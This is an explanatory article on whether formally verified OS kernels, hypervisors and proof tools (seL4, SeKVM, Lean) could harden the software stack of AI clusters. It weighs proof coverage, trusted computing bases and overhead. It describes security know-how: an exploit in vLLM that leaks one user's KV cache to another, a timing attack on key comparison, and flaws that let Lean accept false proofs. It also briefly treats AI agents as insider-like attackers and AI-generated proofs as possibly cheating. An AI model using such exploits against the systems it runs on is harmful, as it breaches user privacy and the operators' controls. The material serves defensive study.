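# Formally verified kernels, compilers and runtimes as trusted components of AI infrastructure

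## What an AI computing stack is made of, and what a proof about software covers

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification for every allowed input. Over the past two decades, researchers and companies have verified some of the software that other software depends on: operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic libraries, and hypervisors, which run several virtual machines on one computer and keep them apart. The clusters that train and serve large AI models use the same kinds of software, but almost all of it is unverified. Whether verified components could serve as hardened layers in those clusters depends on which layers an AI workload passes through and what a proof about each layer covers.

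### From the request to the chip

*Inside vLLM* (Gordic) traces one inference request through vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for running language models. An API server receives the user's prompt over the network and converts it into tokens, the integers that represent pieces of words. It then sends the request to the engine with the shortest queue. Before each step, a scheduler selects the requests that will run together and reserves blocks of GPU memory for their KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the tokens processed so far. Each GPU has a worker process that runs the model by launching a long series of GPU kernels, small programs that run in parallel on the GPU and perform operations such as matrix multiplication. The model outputs a score for every possible next token. The engine samples one token, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the step until it meets a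 stop condition.

Everything described so far runs in ordinary processes, mostly written in Python and C++. To launch a GPU kernel, a process calls CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface, which passes the request to the driver. Part of the driver runs inside the OS kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. In a cloud, the OS kernel often runs in a virtual machine, on a hypervisor that also runs other customers' virtual machines. The next layer down is firmware, the software built into the main board, network card and GPU that starts and manages these devices. The bottom layer is the chip.

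Training uses the same layers below the framework as serving a model does, but it has no public front end and sends far more traffic between machines. In each training step, a data loader reads a batch of examples from storage, the model processes them, and a loss function measures the error. A backward pass then computes gradients, which indicate how each weight should change. The machines combine these gradients over the network, and an optimiser updates the weights. The job periodically writes a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights, to storage.

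*Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts the code in several of these layers. Linux Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) gives a recent figure for the OS kernel.

| Layer | Example | Lines of code | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | vLLM | 146,000 | Shi and colleagues |
| Model library | Transformers | 615,000 | Shi and colleagues |
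| Framework | PyTorch | 2.4 million | Shi and colleagues |
| GPU driver | CUDA driver | 1.4 million | Shi and colleagues |
| OS kernel | Linux 7.2 | 43 million | Linux Magazine |

About 32.4 million of the Linux lines are source code, according to OSTechNix, and the rest are comments and blanks. No machine runs all of that code, because much of it is drivers for hardware the machine lacks. AMD's GPU driver alone accounts for nearly 6.4 million lines.

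The upper layers are hard to prove things about because they are large and change quickly. vLLM loads 244 dynamic libraries, and its developers made about 7,500 changes in a year, roughly twenty a day. A proof about last month's version would need repair before it applied to the current one. Shi and colleagues also found 31 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities for vLLM, 18 for PyTorch and 439 for TensorFlow, another framework. These counts depend on how closely people have examined the code as well as on its quality, but they do not suggest that the code is close to correct.

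### What there is to protect, and from whom

The three assets that matter most are the weights, user data and the integrity of training. The weights are the product of the whole training effort, and a thief who copies them has the model. User data includes prompts, answers and the KV cache derived from them. An attacker who can alter the training data, code or gradients can change what the model learns without stealing anything.

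The attackers differ in the access they start with. Outsiders reach only the public interface. Other tenants run their own code on the same physical machine, separated only by a hypervisor. Insiders hold credentials. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats highly resourced nation-states as the most capable attackers and notes that no commercial testing service can fully simulate them. It also adds a newer attacker, the AI agent. An agent that writes and runs code inside a company's network has an insider's access and can act at a scale that no human insider could match. Even a well-behaved model's code has to run somewhere, and it deserves no more trust than code from a stranger.

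Shi and colleagues used a known vulnerability in an older version of vLLM to run their own code inside the engine. They replaced the function that looks up a request's KV-cache blocks with one that always returned the first request's blocks. Two simulated users, Alice and Bob, each sent a greeting with their name, and both received an answer addressed to Alice. The GPU ran only legitimate GPU kernels, but with the wrong addresses. Because the attack stayed inside the engine's process, which used only its own memory, even a perfect proof about the OS kernel or the hypervisor would not have prevented the leak.

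### What a proof establishes

Suppose the front end checks an API key, the secret string that identifies a customer, with the following function.

```
def same(a, b, n):
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        if a[i] != b[i]:
            return False
        i = i + 1
    return True
```

A specification states precisely what a program must do and must never do. A specification for `same` might require that, whenever `n` is zero or more and `a` and `b` each hold at least `n` bytes, the function finishes, reads nothing outside the two arrays, and returns True exactly when `a[i] = b[i]` for every `i` from 0 to `n − 1`. A pair of 32-byte keys has 2^512 possible values, so tests can check only a sample of them.

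A proof covers them all by using a loop invariant, which is a statement that holds each time execution reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that `i` lies between 0 and `n` and that the first `i` bytes of the arrays agree. It holds at the start because `i` is 0 and there are no bytes to compare yet. If the next bytes of the two arrays match, `i` increases by one and the invariant still holds. If they differ, the function correctly returns False. When `i` reaches `n`, all `n` bytes agree, so the function correctly returns True. The loop ends because `n − i` falls by one on every pass, and every read is at a position below `n`, inside both arrays. The proof establishes functional correctness, which means that the implementation does only what its specification allows.

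A careful reader can follow a correctness proof for a ten-line program unaided, but nobody can do so for ten thousand lines. Verifiers therefore write the proof in a formal language and have a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq or Lean, check each step. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes Lean as both a programming language and a proof assistant, with a small trusted core that checks the proofs.

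Processors do not execute Python, and a production version of `same` would probably compare eight bytes at a time. Refinement connects such versions. A lower-level program refines a higher-level description when the description allows every behaviour of the program:

behaviours(machine code) ⊆ behaviours(source code) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

If both inclusions hold and the specification rules out returning True for two different keys, the machine code cannot do so either.

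The last concept is the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security property to hold. It is usually much larger than the part its designers emphasize. To address the Alice-and-Bob leak, Shi and colleagues built a monitor of 5,600 lines of Rust that encrypts each user's data, so that the serving framework handles only ciphertext. One version also uses confidential computing, in which the processor shields a virtual machine's memory from the host. This version removes vLLM and its dependencies (3.6 million lines) from the trusted computing base, along with a host system and cloud software that they put at over 30 million lines. The base still includes the monitor, a cut-down Linux of a million lines, the 1.4-million-line CUDA driver, and a CUDA runtime library of unknown size. The monitor has no proof, and a proof of it would cover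 about 0.2% of the trusted lines that have been counted.

### What a proof leaves out

If the caller of `same` sets `n` to the length of the key that the customer sent, an attacker can send an empty key. Then `n` is 0, so there are no bytes to compare and the function returns True, as its specification requires. The error is in the specification, which should have required keys of equal, fixed length. No proof assistant can detect this, and Lean's manual accordingly separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means.

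Specialists make such mistakes too. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports two errors in a verified library from the company Cryspen. Both are in the library's mathematical specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers. Symbolic Software was in open dispute with Cryspen at the time, so this is one party's account. Such errors are ordinary, and they become harder to catch when an AI system writes both the specification and the code.

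A second gap is timing, which the proof doesn't cover because the specification doesn't mention it. The function stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with more correct leading bytes takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure the difference can recover the key one byte at a time, in at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses, whereas a blind search would have 256^32 possibilities to try. Over a noisy network, the attacker must repeat each guess many times, which slows the attack but doesn't stop it.

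A proof about software does not cover hardware faults, such as a stray particle flipping the bit that holds the answer. *What the Proofs Assume*, published by the project behind the verified OS kernel seL4, lists what the kernel's proof leaves out, including cosmic rays, faulty chips, about 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors, and some 1,200 lines of boot code. It also lists the assumption that devices able to write to memory directly are absent or well behaved, which matters especially for AI clusters because GPUs and fast network cards are such devices.

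Many of the practical failures are likely to be in the code around the verified part. In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. A central theorem states that for any input under a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. This theorem alone is weak, because two functions that copied their input unchanged would satisfy it, but the project also proved more about the compression format. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that an AI agent tested the code with fuzzers, tools that run a program on huge numbers of mutated inputs. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified application code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere.

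The first bug was in the code that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. That code accepted the size written in a file's header and tried to reserve exabytes of memory. The second bug was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To allocate an array of `n` bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for bookkeeping. For `n = 2^64 − 1`, the sum exceeds what a 64-bit number can hold and wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program can read file data into memory far past the end of them. Every Lean program that allocates such arrays depends on this allocation function, even if the program itself has been proved correct.

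Even the proof assistant belongs to the trusted computing base. In July, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a flaw in its core checker that could let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, including a false one. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that it had found a text-handling function whose compiled code and logical definition gave different results on extreme inputs. It used that contradiction to derive a bogus one-line proof of the theorem. This flaw was outside the core checker, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed that the proof relied on compiled code.

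An honest author is unlikely to run into either flaw by accident. The flaws matter when the proof comes from someone with a reason to cheat, and Lean's guidance puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. It recommends building such proofs in a sandbox and running them through independent checkers. For other proofs, it is better to follow seL4's advice and worry about the assumptions first, since they are much more likely to cause trouble than the checker.

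### Why infrastructure is the more modest target

The most ambitious hopes for proof in AI safety concerned the behaviour of AI systems themselves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, called for a world model that describes how the system affects its environment, a safety specification stated in terms of that model, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the model. The world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Andrew Dickson replied that nobody can supply such a model. He argued that proofs concern symbols, and that proving a DNA synthesiser will never make anything harmful would require a predictive model of viruses in human bodies. A leading simulation at the time covered only twenty minutes in the life of one minimal cell. Other critics added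 that nobody knows how to predict what a large neural network will do, or how to define "safe" precisely enough to prove it.

That objection does not apply in the same form to the conventional software below the model. A hypervisor interacts with a documented instruction set and a finite list of calls, and the property "no virtual machine can read another's memory" can be stated in terms of them. Dickson conceded as much for the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified the onboard software but proved nothing about the landing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists building systems from smaller verified components, starting with the hardware, among its research directions. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among AI security priorities, though the paper discloses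 that one co-author co-founded a company with a commercial interest in that item. Part of Dickson's objection still applies. Somebody has to establish that the deployed hardware matches the hardware described in the proof, and no theorem about a hypervisor shows whether the AI model's answers are true or harmless.

### The price of a proof and the price of protection

Verified systems have a reputation for needing a lot of resources, which can refer to two unrelated things, proof labour and run-time overhead. Engineers do the proof work before deployment and again when the code changes, and it adds nothing to the running time. Run-time overhead is the extra time or hardware that a protected system uses compared with the unprotected one. It comes from the design, for instance from crossing between isolated components or encrypting data in transit, so an unverified system of the same design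 would have it too. Sometimes a proof saves running time. Once a verifier has shown that `same` stays inside its arrays, for example, the compiler can leave out the bounds checks.

A rough estimate of the overhead needs three numbers. If a protected design adds n operations to each step, each costing c, and the unprotected step lasts T, then

overhead = n · c / T

In an invented example, isolation adds 200 operations of 2 microseconds each to a 30-millisecond step that produces one token. This lengthens the step by 0.4 milliseconds, or about 1.3%. The same 200 operations would lengthen a four-second training step, also invented, by 0.01%.

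The formula assumes that the GPU waits for every extra operation, which good engineering can avoid. Shi and colleagues track the ownership of GPU memory on the CPU while the GPU is still busy with earlier work. In one configuration, a cache that kept the tracking from waiting on the GPU raised throughput by 50%. With this cache and their other optimisations, the whole scheme reduced vLLM's throughput by at most 4.1%. Engineers can also reduce n. vLLM uses CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of GPU work once and replay it as a unit, and Gordic credits them with cutting launch overhead. The term c is harder to control when the operation is encryption, because encrypting more data takes longer. When Shi and colleagues added confidential computing and a decoding method that involves more traffic between CPU and GPU, the loss reached 10.7%, nearly all of it from the hardware's encrypted link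 rather than their own monitor.

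## Verified operating-system kernels

A bug in the OS kernel can undo every protection in the software above it. Nobody has proved Linux correct. Most verified OS kernels are microkernels, which keep only the functions that need full privileges and leave file systems, network code and device drivers to ordinary processes. The best known is seL4, whose C code a team in Sydney proved correct in 2009. Heiser's *seL4* (2026) puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines. Size matters because verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, so a specification ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work.

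### Capabilities

seL4 provides threads, address spaces, message passing between processes, and control over interrupts and processor time. To use any of these, a process needs a capability, which is an unforgeable reference to one object combined with certain rights over it. seL4 stores the capabilities itself, so a process cannot alter the ones it holds or invent new ones. There are six system calls, and five of them require a capability. The sixth only gives up the processor.

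Suppose a network front end holds a capability to send messages to a key store, but no capability to access the key store's memory. An attacker who takes over the front end can send the key store hostile requests but cannot read the keys directly. Under Linux, by contrast, a process normally gets all the rights of the user who started it.

seL4 also uses capabilities to control memory allocation. At boot, it gives capabilities for all free memory to one initial process, which distributes them to other processes. To create a thread, a process must supply the memory for seL4's record of that thread from its own share. It therefore cannot use up the memory of seL4 or of another process.

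### From the specification to the binary

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows how they differ. In the abstract specification, 4,900 lines of Isabelle/HOL, the scheduler may pick any runnable thread or leave the processor idle. In the executable specification, it must search a queue for each priority, starting from the highest. The team wrote this level as a Haskell prototype, which a tool translated into Isabelle. The C code, 8,700 lines long, implements the queues with pointers and arrays.

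The C scheduler always picks one particular thread. That thread is among those the abstract specification allows, so the C code complies. The full proof establishes this for every operation, in two steps:

C code refines executable specification, and executable specification refines abstract specification

Refinement is transitive, so the C code refines the abstract specification. Each step relies on a relation R that links a concrete state s to an abstract state σ. For example, R might require a linked list in memory to contain exactly the threads in an abstract set. The team then proved that

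if R(σ, s) holds and the lower level can step from s to s′, the higher level can step from σ to some σ′ with R(σ′, s′)

If the two levels start in linked states, their states stay linked after any sequence of steps. In the model, user programs can do anything to the memory they can access, so the theorem covers malicious programs too.

Most of the work went into invariants. The loop in `same` needed one, and seL4 needed more than 150, all of which every operation has to preserve. Some of them make the code faster. Before seL4 reuses a region of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to an object inside it, and searching the whole machine for references would be slow. Two of the invariants guarantee that every object in use has a capability somewhere, and that any capability for an object inside a free region descends from the region's own capability. Nothing inside the region is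 therefore in use if the region's capability has no descendants, which seL4 can check with one pointer comparison.

The finished theorem implies that, as long as its assumptions hold, seL4 never crashes, never dereferences a null pointer and returns from every system call. Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification exposed another 144. Many were typos. In one place, the code tested for "no interrupt" by comparing with null, but the interrupt controller signals it with 0xFF.

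The 2009 seL4 proof covered the kernel's C code but assumed the compiler translated it correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a later tool that removed this assumption through translation validation, in which automated solvers prove that the compiled machine code behaves as the C code does. *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, lists this result for 32-bit ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors.

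### Integrity and confidentiality as theorems

To guard against errors in the specification itself, Klein and colleagues also proved that it has certain security properties, and refinement carries them down to the code. They start from a policy, a graph that assigns each thread and each piece of memory a label and records which rights each label has over the others. A state conforms to the policy if nobody in it has more authority than the graph allows. Two theorems then cover any step from a state s to a state s′:

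- Authority confinement: if s conforms to the policy, so does s′.
- Integrity: if s conforms to the policy, s′ differs from s only in ways that the policy permits the running thread to cause.

A right to read, for example, permits no change, while a right to send a message may let a thread wake the receiver. The policy has to be sensible, because a thread that may pass its rights to another label can spread authority. The theorems apply to untrusted threads, and any thread with broader powers needs its own proof.

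In simplified form, the confidentiality theorem is that if two runs start in states that agree on everything the policy lets a domain (a group of isolated programs) learn about, they still agree on those things after each step. Secrets elsewhere therefore cannot affect what the programs in that domain can observe. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that this holds only between domains that seL4 schedules separately, not between arbitrary threads.

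Each domain runs in fixed time slots, and a slot is wasted when its domain has nothing to do. Developers used to compile one schedule into seL4 for the lifetime of the system. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends and maintains the proofs, announced a verified interface in June for loading schedules at run time. A system can now use long slots while virtual machines start and shorter ones afterwards.

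### Which proofs hold on which processor

The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with Trustworthy Systems' list of binary proofs and Proofcraft's 2026 results.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMv7 (32-bit) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARMv7, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No |
| AArch64 (64-bit Arm), hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
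| RISC-V (64-bit) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RISC-V (64-bit), MCS | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No |
| x86-64, no hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No |
| Any processor, several cores | No | No | No |

MCS stands for mixed-criticality systems, in which urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor. The MCS configuration can cap a task's processor time, for instance by allowing a network driver 2 microseconds in every 10. Proofcraft is now porting the proof to 64-bit Arm (AArch64). The August result for AArch64 had to account for virtual processors and floating-point units, whose contents can stay in physical registers after seL4 switches to another program.

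The x86-64 row is discouraging for AI clusters because most GPU servers use x86 processors, and the x86-64 version has no security theorems and no proof for hosting virtual machines. The last row matters even more. The talk *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) qualifies the phrase "most highly assured operating system kernel" with the footnote "only when running on a single core".

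seL4 does run on several cores, but without a proof. In that version, the cores share one copy of seL4 and take turns to enter it by holding a lock. An evaluation in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) found that this can add around 50% to the cost of critical operations. The alternative is a multikernel, with a separate copy of seL4 on each core. This avoids locks inside seL4 and keeps each copy close to the sequential program that the existing proof describes. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the multikernel proofs for completion in the third quarter of 2028.

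### What seL4 takes on trust

seL4's list of assumptions covers the hardware, assembly and boot code, as well as the management of caches and of the TLB, which stores recent address translations. The team also acknowledges a weaker point in its treatment of virtual memory. It proved the conditions under which seL4's own memory accesses behave normally, but it drew up the list of conditions by hand, and the proof assistant could not check that the list was complete. The confidentiality theorem does not cover timing channels, so a program that measures how long its own memory accesses take may still learn what another program did to a shared cache.

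The assumption about devices that access memory directly is the hardest to meet on a GPU node. The usual safeguard is an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, but none of the verified configurations covers it. The isolation theorem would therefore depend on unproved code and hardware settings.

The seL4 Foundation reports no functional-correctness defects in seL4's verified code since 2009. Over the same period, seL4's developers found small defects in every category of unverified code, including the boot code. They also found defects in the multicore version and in the support for x86 virtualisation, both of which a GPU server would need.

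### Size and effort

Published figures for the effort behind seL4 range from about 10 to 25 person-years because they cover different work. Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that the proof specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, 8 for the step from the abstract to the executable specification and fewer than 3 for the step down to C. Another 9 person-years went into tools, libraries and proof automation that other projects can reuse, bringing the proof's total to about 20. Designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years. Trustworthy Systems' figure of 25 covers everything from design and documentation to verification.

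A reasonable estimate for a project similar to seL4 is closer to 11 person-years than 25, and the seL4 team expected a repeat with the same methods to take 6. Even at 11 person-years, the proof took five times as much work as the code. The original proof was 200,000 lines long, about 23 for each line of C, and extensions have since brought the total to more than a million.

The effort required for later changes depends less on their size than on which invariants they affect. One new system call, which combined several existing ones, took a day to write and less than a week to verify. A change to how programs reply to messages affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year, because it broke assumptions throughout the proof. At these rates, verification is practical for a small, stable OS kernel but not for vLLM, which receives twenty changes a day.

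### Speed

A system built on a microkernel passes messages where Linux would often make an internal function call, so its run-time overhead depends largely on how long each message takes. In 2009, Klein and colleagues measured 224 processor cycles for a one-way message in seL4 on a 532 MHz ARM11 board. OKL4, a related microkernel with hand-written assembly code for passing messages, took 206 cycles on the same board.

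The proof had a small effect on speed. Verifying the fast path, the optimised code for common messages, exposed some corner-case errors, and the extra checks raised its running time to 259 cycles. Further tuning reduced this to 227. The best unverified version took 188, and Klein and colleagues attribute the gap to optimisations that nobody had yet verified, not to a limit of the method.

The seL4 Foundation's *Performance*, generated on 1 December 2026, gives current figures for message passing. On a 1.9 GHz Arm Cortex-A57 in an NVIDIA Jetson TX1 board, a call to another process takes 419 cycles and the reply takes 431, or about 0.45 microseconds for the round trip. On a 3.4 GHz Intel i7-4770, they take 801 and 647 cycles, or about 0.43 microseconds. The Intel measurement uses the fast path, which the x86 proof does not cover. The foundation calls seL4 the fastest OS kernel for message passing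 and claims it is 2 to 10 times faster than other microkernels, but it does not publish measurements of those kernels alongside its own.

At 0.45 microseconds each, 200 message round trips would lengthen a 30-millisecond token step by 0.3%. That figure comes from favourable measurements of short messages, and real services also need time to do the requested work. Still, message passing is unlikely to be what keeps seL4 out of AI clusters.

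### Other verified OS kernels

Two other projects address seL4's main weaknesses, its single-core limit and its manual proofs. In *CertiKOS*, Gu, Shao and colleagues (2016) verified an OS kernel of 6,500 lines of C and x86 assembly that several cores can run at once, each locking only the data it needs. They built the proof in layers in Rocq, so that code in one layer could rely on a simple description of the layer below. This shows that multicore proofs are feasible, but seL4's code is very different and would need its own proof.

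Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote Atmosphere, a microkernel in Rust, and verified it with Verus, which passes most proof obligations to an automated solver. Rust's ownership rules limit which parts of a program can modify the same data, which removes much of the pointer reasoning that seL4's proof required. Atmosphere needed fewer than ten lines of proof per line of code. However, its users have to trust Verus, the solver and the Rust compiler, whereas seL4's main proof is checked by Isabelle's small proof checker.

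The seL4 community is also turning to automated verification. UNSW Sydney's LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, consists mostly of components with fewer than 500 lines of code. Heiser reports early signs that automated tools can verify components of this size, and expects the verification of LionsOS to finish in 2027.

### Why seL4 does not replace Linux on a GPU node

PyTorch, vLLM and the CUDA libraries depend on Linux services, and seL4 has no file system, network stack or device drivers of its own. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". LionsOS supplies some of the missing parts, and its drivers can be small. Its driver for one embedded Ethernet controller has 569 lines, against 4,775 for the Linux driver. A GPU driver would be much harder to replace, because developers would have to rewrite the 1.4 million lines of the CUDA driver and keep up with every new generation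 of NVIDIA hardware.

LionsOS can instead run an unmodified Linux driver in a virtual machine. This isolates the driver from the rest of the system, provided the IOMMU works, but it adds run-time overhead and leaves the driver as bug-prone as before. On a GPU node, that virtual machine would hold the driver, the framework and probably the weights, so most of what an attacker wants would be inside it.

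Server hardware is another obstacle. The seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* lists mostly embedded boards, along with generic PCs. Modern server firmware starts an x86 processor in 64-bit mode, while seL4's boot code is written for an older mode. Servers also start and stop programs constantly, whereas LionsOS fixes its components and their connections in advance. The Carrels project adds containers that a system can create, move and destroy while running, but its summit abstract describes seL4's use in large server environments as "underexplored". Few engineers know how to design systems on seL4. According to Heiser, most successful deployments so far involved seL4's creators or companies that hired several UNSW graduates.

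### Where seL4 could fit

The better candidates are small machines with a narrow job. One is a gateway between the internet and a cluster, which needs little more than a network driver and filtering code. The seL4 Foundation already runs its website on LionsOS with native drivers, and LionsOS developers have built a firewall. Another candidate is a key store that releases the decryption key for model weights, since it handles few requests and can run on one core. A third is a management controller, the small processor that switches a server on and off and updates its firmware. These controllers often use Arm chips, for which seL4 has its strongest proofs. The gateway's filter and the key store's release rules would still need to be correct, because seL4 delivers any request that its policy allows, even one that should be refused.

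seL4 could also shrink the trusted computing base inside a confidential virtual machine, where the design by Shi and colleagues still relies on a cut-down Linux. Researchers at the Fraunhofer institute AISEC have prepared a version of seL4 that boots in such a machine on AMD processors, according to the seL4 Foundation's summit programme, and are adding remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what software is running. That would suit a key service. It would not suit the part of the system that needs CUDA.

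seL4's remaining role is to host Linux as a guest, with separate virtual machines for workloads such as model serving and code written by an AI agent. seL4 would keep an attacker in one guest from reaching the other, but it could not stop vLLM from sending one user's answer to another user. Its proofs cover hypervisor mode on AArch64 but not on x86. SeKVM (a version of Linux's hypervisor with a verified core) and Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine offer a more direct route to this isolation because both were designed for server hardware from the start.

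## Verified hypervisors and separation between virtual machines

When two competing companies' virtual machines share one computer, the hypervisor keeps them apart mainly by controlling which memory each can reach.

### Second-stage address translation

Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses. On an ordinary computer, the OS kernel keeps page tables, which tell the processor where each block of virtual addresses (a page, usually 4 KB) sits in physical memory. The OS kernel in a virtual machine keeps such tables too, but the addresses they yield are not the real ones. The processor translates them a second time, using tables that only the hypervisor can change:

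virtual address → guest physical address → host physical address

A guest (the system inside a virtual machine) can write anything in its own page tables, but it cannot address a page that the hypervisor leaves out of the guest's second-stage table.

Suppose tenants A and B have two pages each.

| Virtual machine | Guest page | Host page |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| A | 1 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 5 |

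A program in virtual machine A reads guest physical address 0x1A30. A 4 KB page holds 0x1000 bytes, so the first digit is the page number and the last three give the position within the page. A's table maps guest page 1 to host page 7, so the processor reads 0x7A30. If a bug makes the hypervisor write 8 in that entry instead of 7, the same instruction reads 0x8A30, which is inside B's page 0, where B might keep a decryption key. The processor raises no error because it is following A's table correctly, and B has no sign of a problem because its table is correct. If the entry also permits writing, A can change B's data.

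The property to prove is that, apart from pages shared on purpose, no host page appears in two tenants' tables:

host pages of A ∩ host pages of B = ∅

When the hypervisor takes a page away from A, it must also flush the old translation from the TLB and erase the page before B gets it. The IOMMU, which controls devices' access to memory, needs correct tables of its own.

On a machine with several cores, an entry that is wrong for only a moment can leak data. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues) illustrates this with a faulty update function.

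```
lock(table_A)
table_A[1] = 8     # wrong
table_A[1] = 7     # right
unlock(table_A)
```

The table is correct when the function finishes, and the lock keeps other hypervisor code away from it until then. But the lock does not stop the address-translation hardware from reading the table, so a program on another of A's cores can read B's key between the two writes. If a refinement proof covers only the table's state before and after the locked section, this function would be proved equivalent to a correct one.

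### SeKVM: a small core inside Linux's hypervisor

Li and colleagues at Columbia University wanted to verify KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. They estimated that KVM and the Linux code integrated with it total more than two million lines, far too many to prove correct. Most of that code schedules virtual machines, finds free memory and emulates devices, and doesn't need access to tenants' data. The team moved the functions that do need access into a small core, KCore, and treated everything else, including Linux itself, as potentially hostile. They call the untrusted part KServ and the whole system SeKVM.

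KCore runs at the Arm processor's hypervisor privilege level, and KServ runs one level below it. KServ has a second-stage table of its own, so it can reach only the memory that KCore allows. When a virtual machine needs another page, the two parts divide the work:

1. KServ picks a free page and passes its number to KCore.
2. KCore checks that no virtual machine owns the page and that none of KServ's devices can reach it.
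3. KCore removes the page from KServ's table and adds it to the virtual machine's table.
4. When the virtual machine gives the page up, KCore fills it with zeros before KServ can use it again.

KServ can choose a bad page, or refuse to supply one, but it can't read the page once the virtual machine has it.

The main theorem compares two runs, as seL4's confidentiality theorem does. Let V(σ, p) be the part of the machine's state σ that is private to p, where p is either KServ or a virtual machine. It includes p's registers and the contents of its memory. In simplified form, for runs from σ₁ to σ₁′ and from σ₂ to σ₂′:

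if V(σ₁, p) = V(σ₂, p), then V(σ₁′, p) = V(σ₂′, p)

If p is KServ and the two starting states differ only in B's key, KServ's view is the same in both runs, so nothing KServ does can depend on the key. For integrity, the team proved that neither KServ nor another virtual machine can alter B's private data. The proof makes no assumptions about KServ's code, so it still holds if an attacker takes over the host's Linux.

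Taken literally, this condition would rule out networking, because B's packets go through KServ's drivers and even an encrypted packet changes when the secret inside it changes. In the proof, Li and colleagues therefore replace deliberately released data with an arbitrary value that depends only on the reader's own state. The theorem then holds whether or not B encrypted the packet, so it does not protect a virtual machine that sends its key in plain text.

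Proving the theorem exposed five bugs in earlier versions of SeKVM. In one, KCore checked who owned the first 4 KB of a 2 MB huge page but not the other 511 4 KB pieces, so KServ could access a virtual machine's memory. Another was a race that could give KServ and a virtual machine the same page, and two more involved devices' access to memory. A proof of functional correctness alone could have missed such errors, because the specification itself may be insecure.

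### What SeKVM cost

KCore has 3,800 lines of C and assembly, plus 10,100 lines from HACL*, a separately verified cryptographic library. The SeKVM team changed only about 1,500 lines of existing KVM code. The implementation took one person-year, and the proof, 32,700 lines in Rocq (then called Coq), took two more. The proof specific to seL4 took 11 person-years for roughly twice as much code, and it covers only one core. The SeKVM team had a head start because it built on the layered method of CertiKOS, whose lead author was also on the team.

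The run-time overhead depends on how often a virtual machine has to enter the hypervisor. An empty call into the hypervisor and back took 3,720 processor cycles, 28% more than the 2,896 cycles on ordinary KVM. Three other basic operations took 17% to 27% longer. Most real applications, including a web server and databases, ran about as fast as on ordinary KVM, with less than 10% overhead compared with running directly on the hardware.

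The worst case was sending bulk data over the network, because SeKVM's guest had to call KCore to share the memory for each packet, whereas ordinary KVM sends packets in batches. These calls could slow AI training, in which machines exchange gradients constantly, unless the virtual machine directly controls its network card. SeKVM supports that arrangement, and a training server would probably use it, but the benchmarks did not test it. They ran on an eight-core Arm server with 16 GB of memory and no GPU.

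On a 2 GHz processor, the 824 extra cycles per call would take about 0.4 microseconds. Two hundred calls per token step would add about 0.3% to the step's time, much the same overhead as seL4's messages.

Users of SeKVM still have to trust the compiler, the proof assistant and the model of the hardware. The proofs do not cover side channels, and no single theorem joins the proofs about the C code, the assembly and the cryptographic library. *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a more realistic hardware model with TLBs and caches, and verified versions of KVM from Linux 4.18 and 5.4. Linux has since reached version 7.2, so anyone deploying SeKVM today would first have to port it.

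### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) instead wrote its core from scratch. Its Nitro Hypervisor has separated customers' virtual machines since 2017, but it also contains device drivers and business logic, and it was not designed for verification. AWS moved isolation into a new component written in Rust, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which became generally available in June 2026 on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor.

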